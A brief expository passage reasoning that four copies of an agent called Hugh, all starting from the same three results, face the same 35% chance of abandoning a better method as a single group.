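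Four copies of Hugh would gain nothing by working apart in this example. They would all start with the same three results, so the chance that they all abandon the better method is 35%, the same as for one group.
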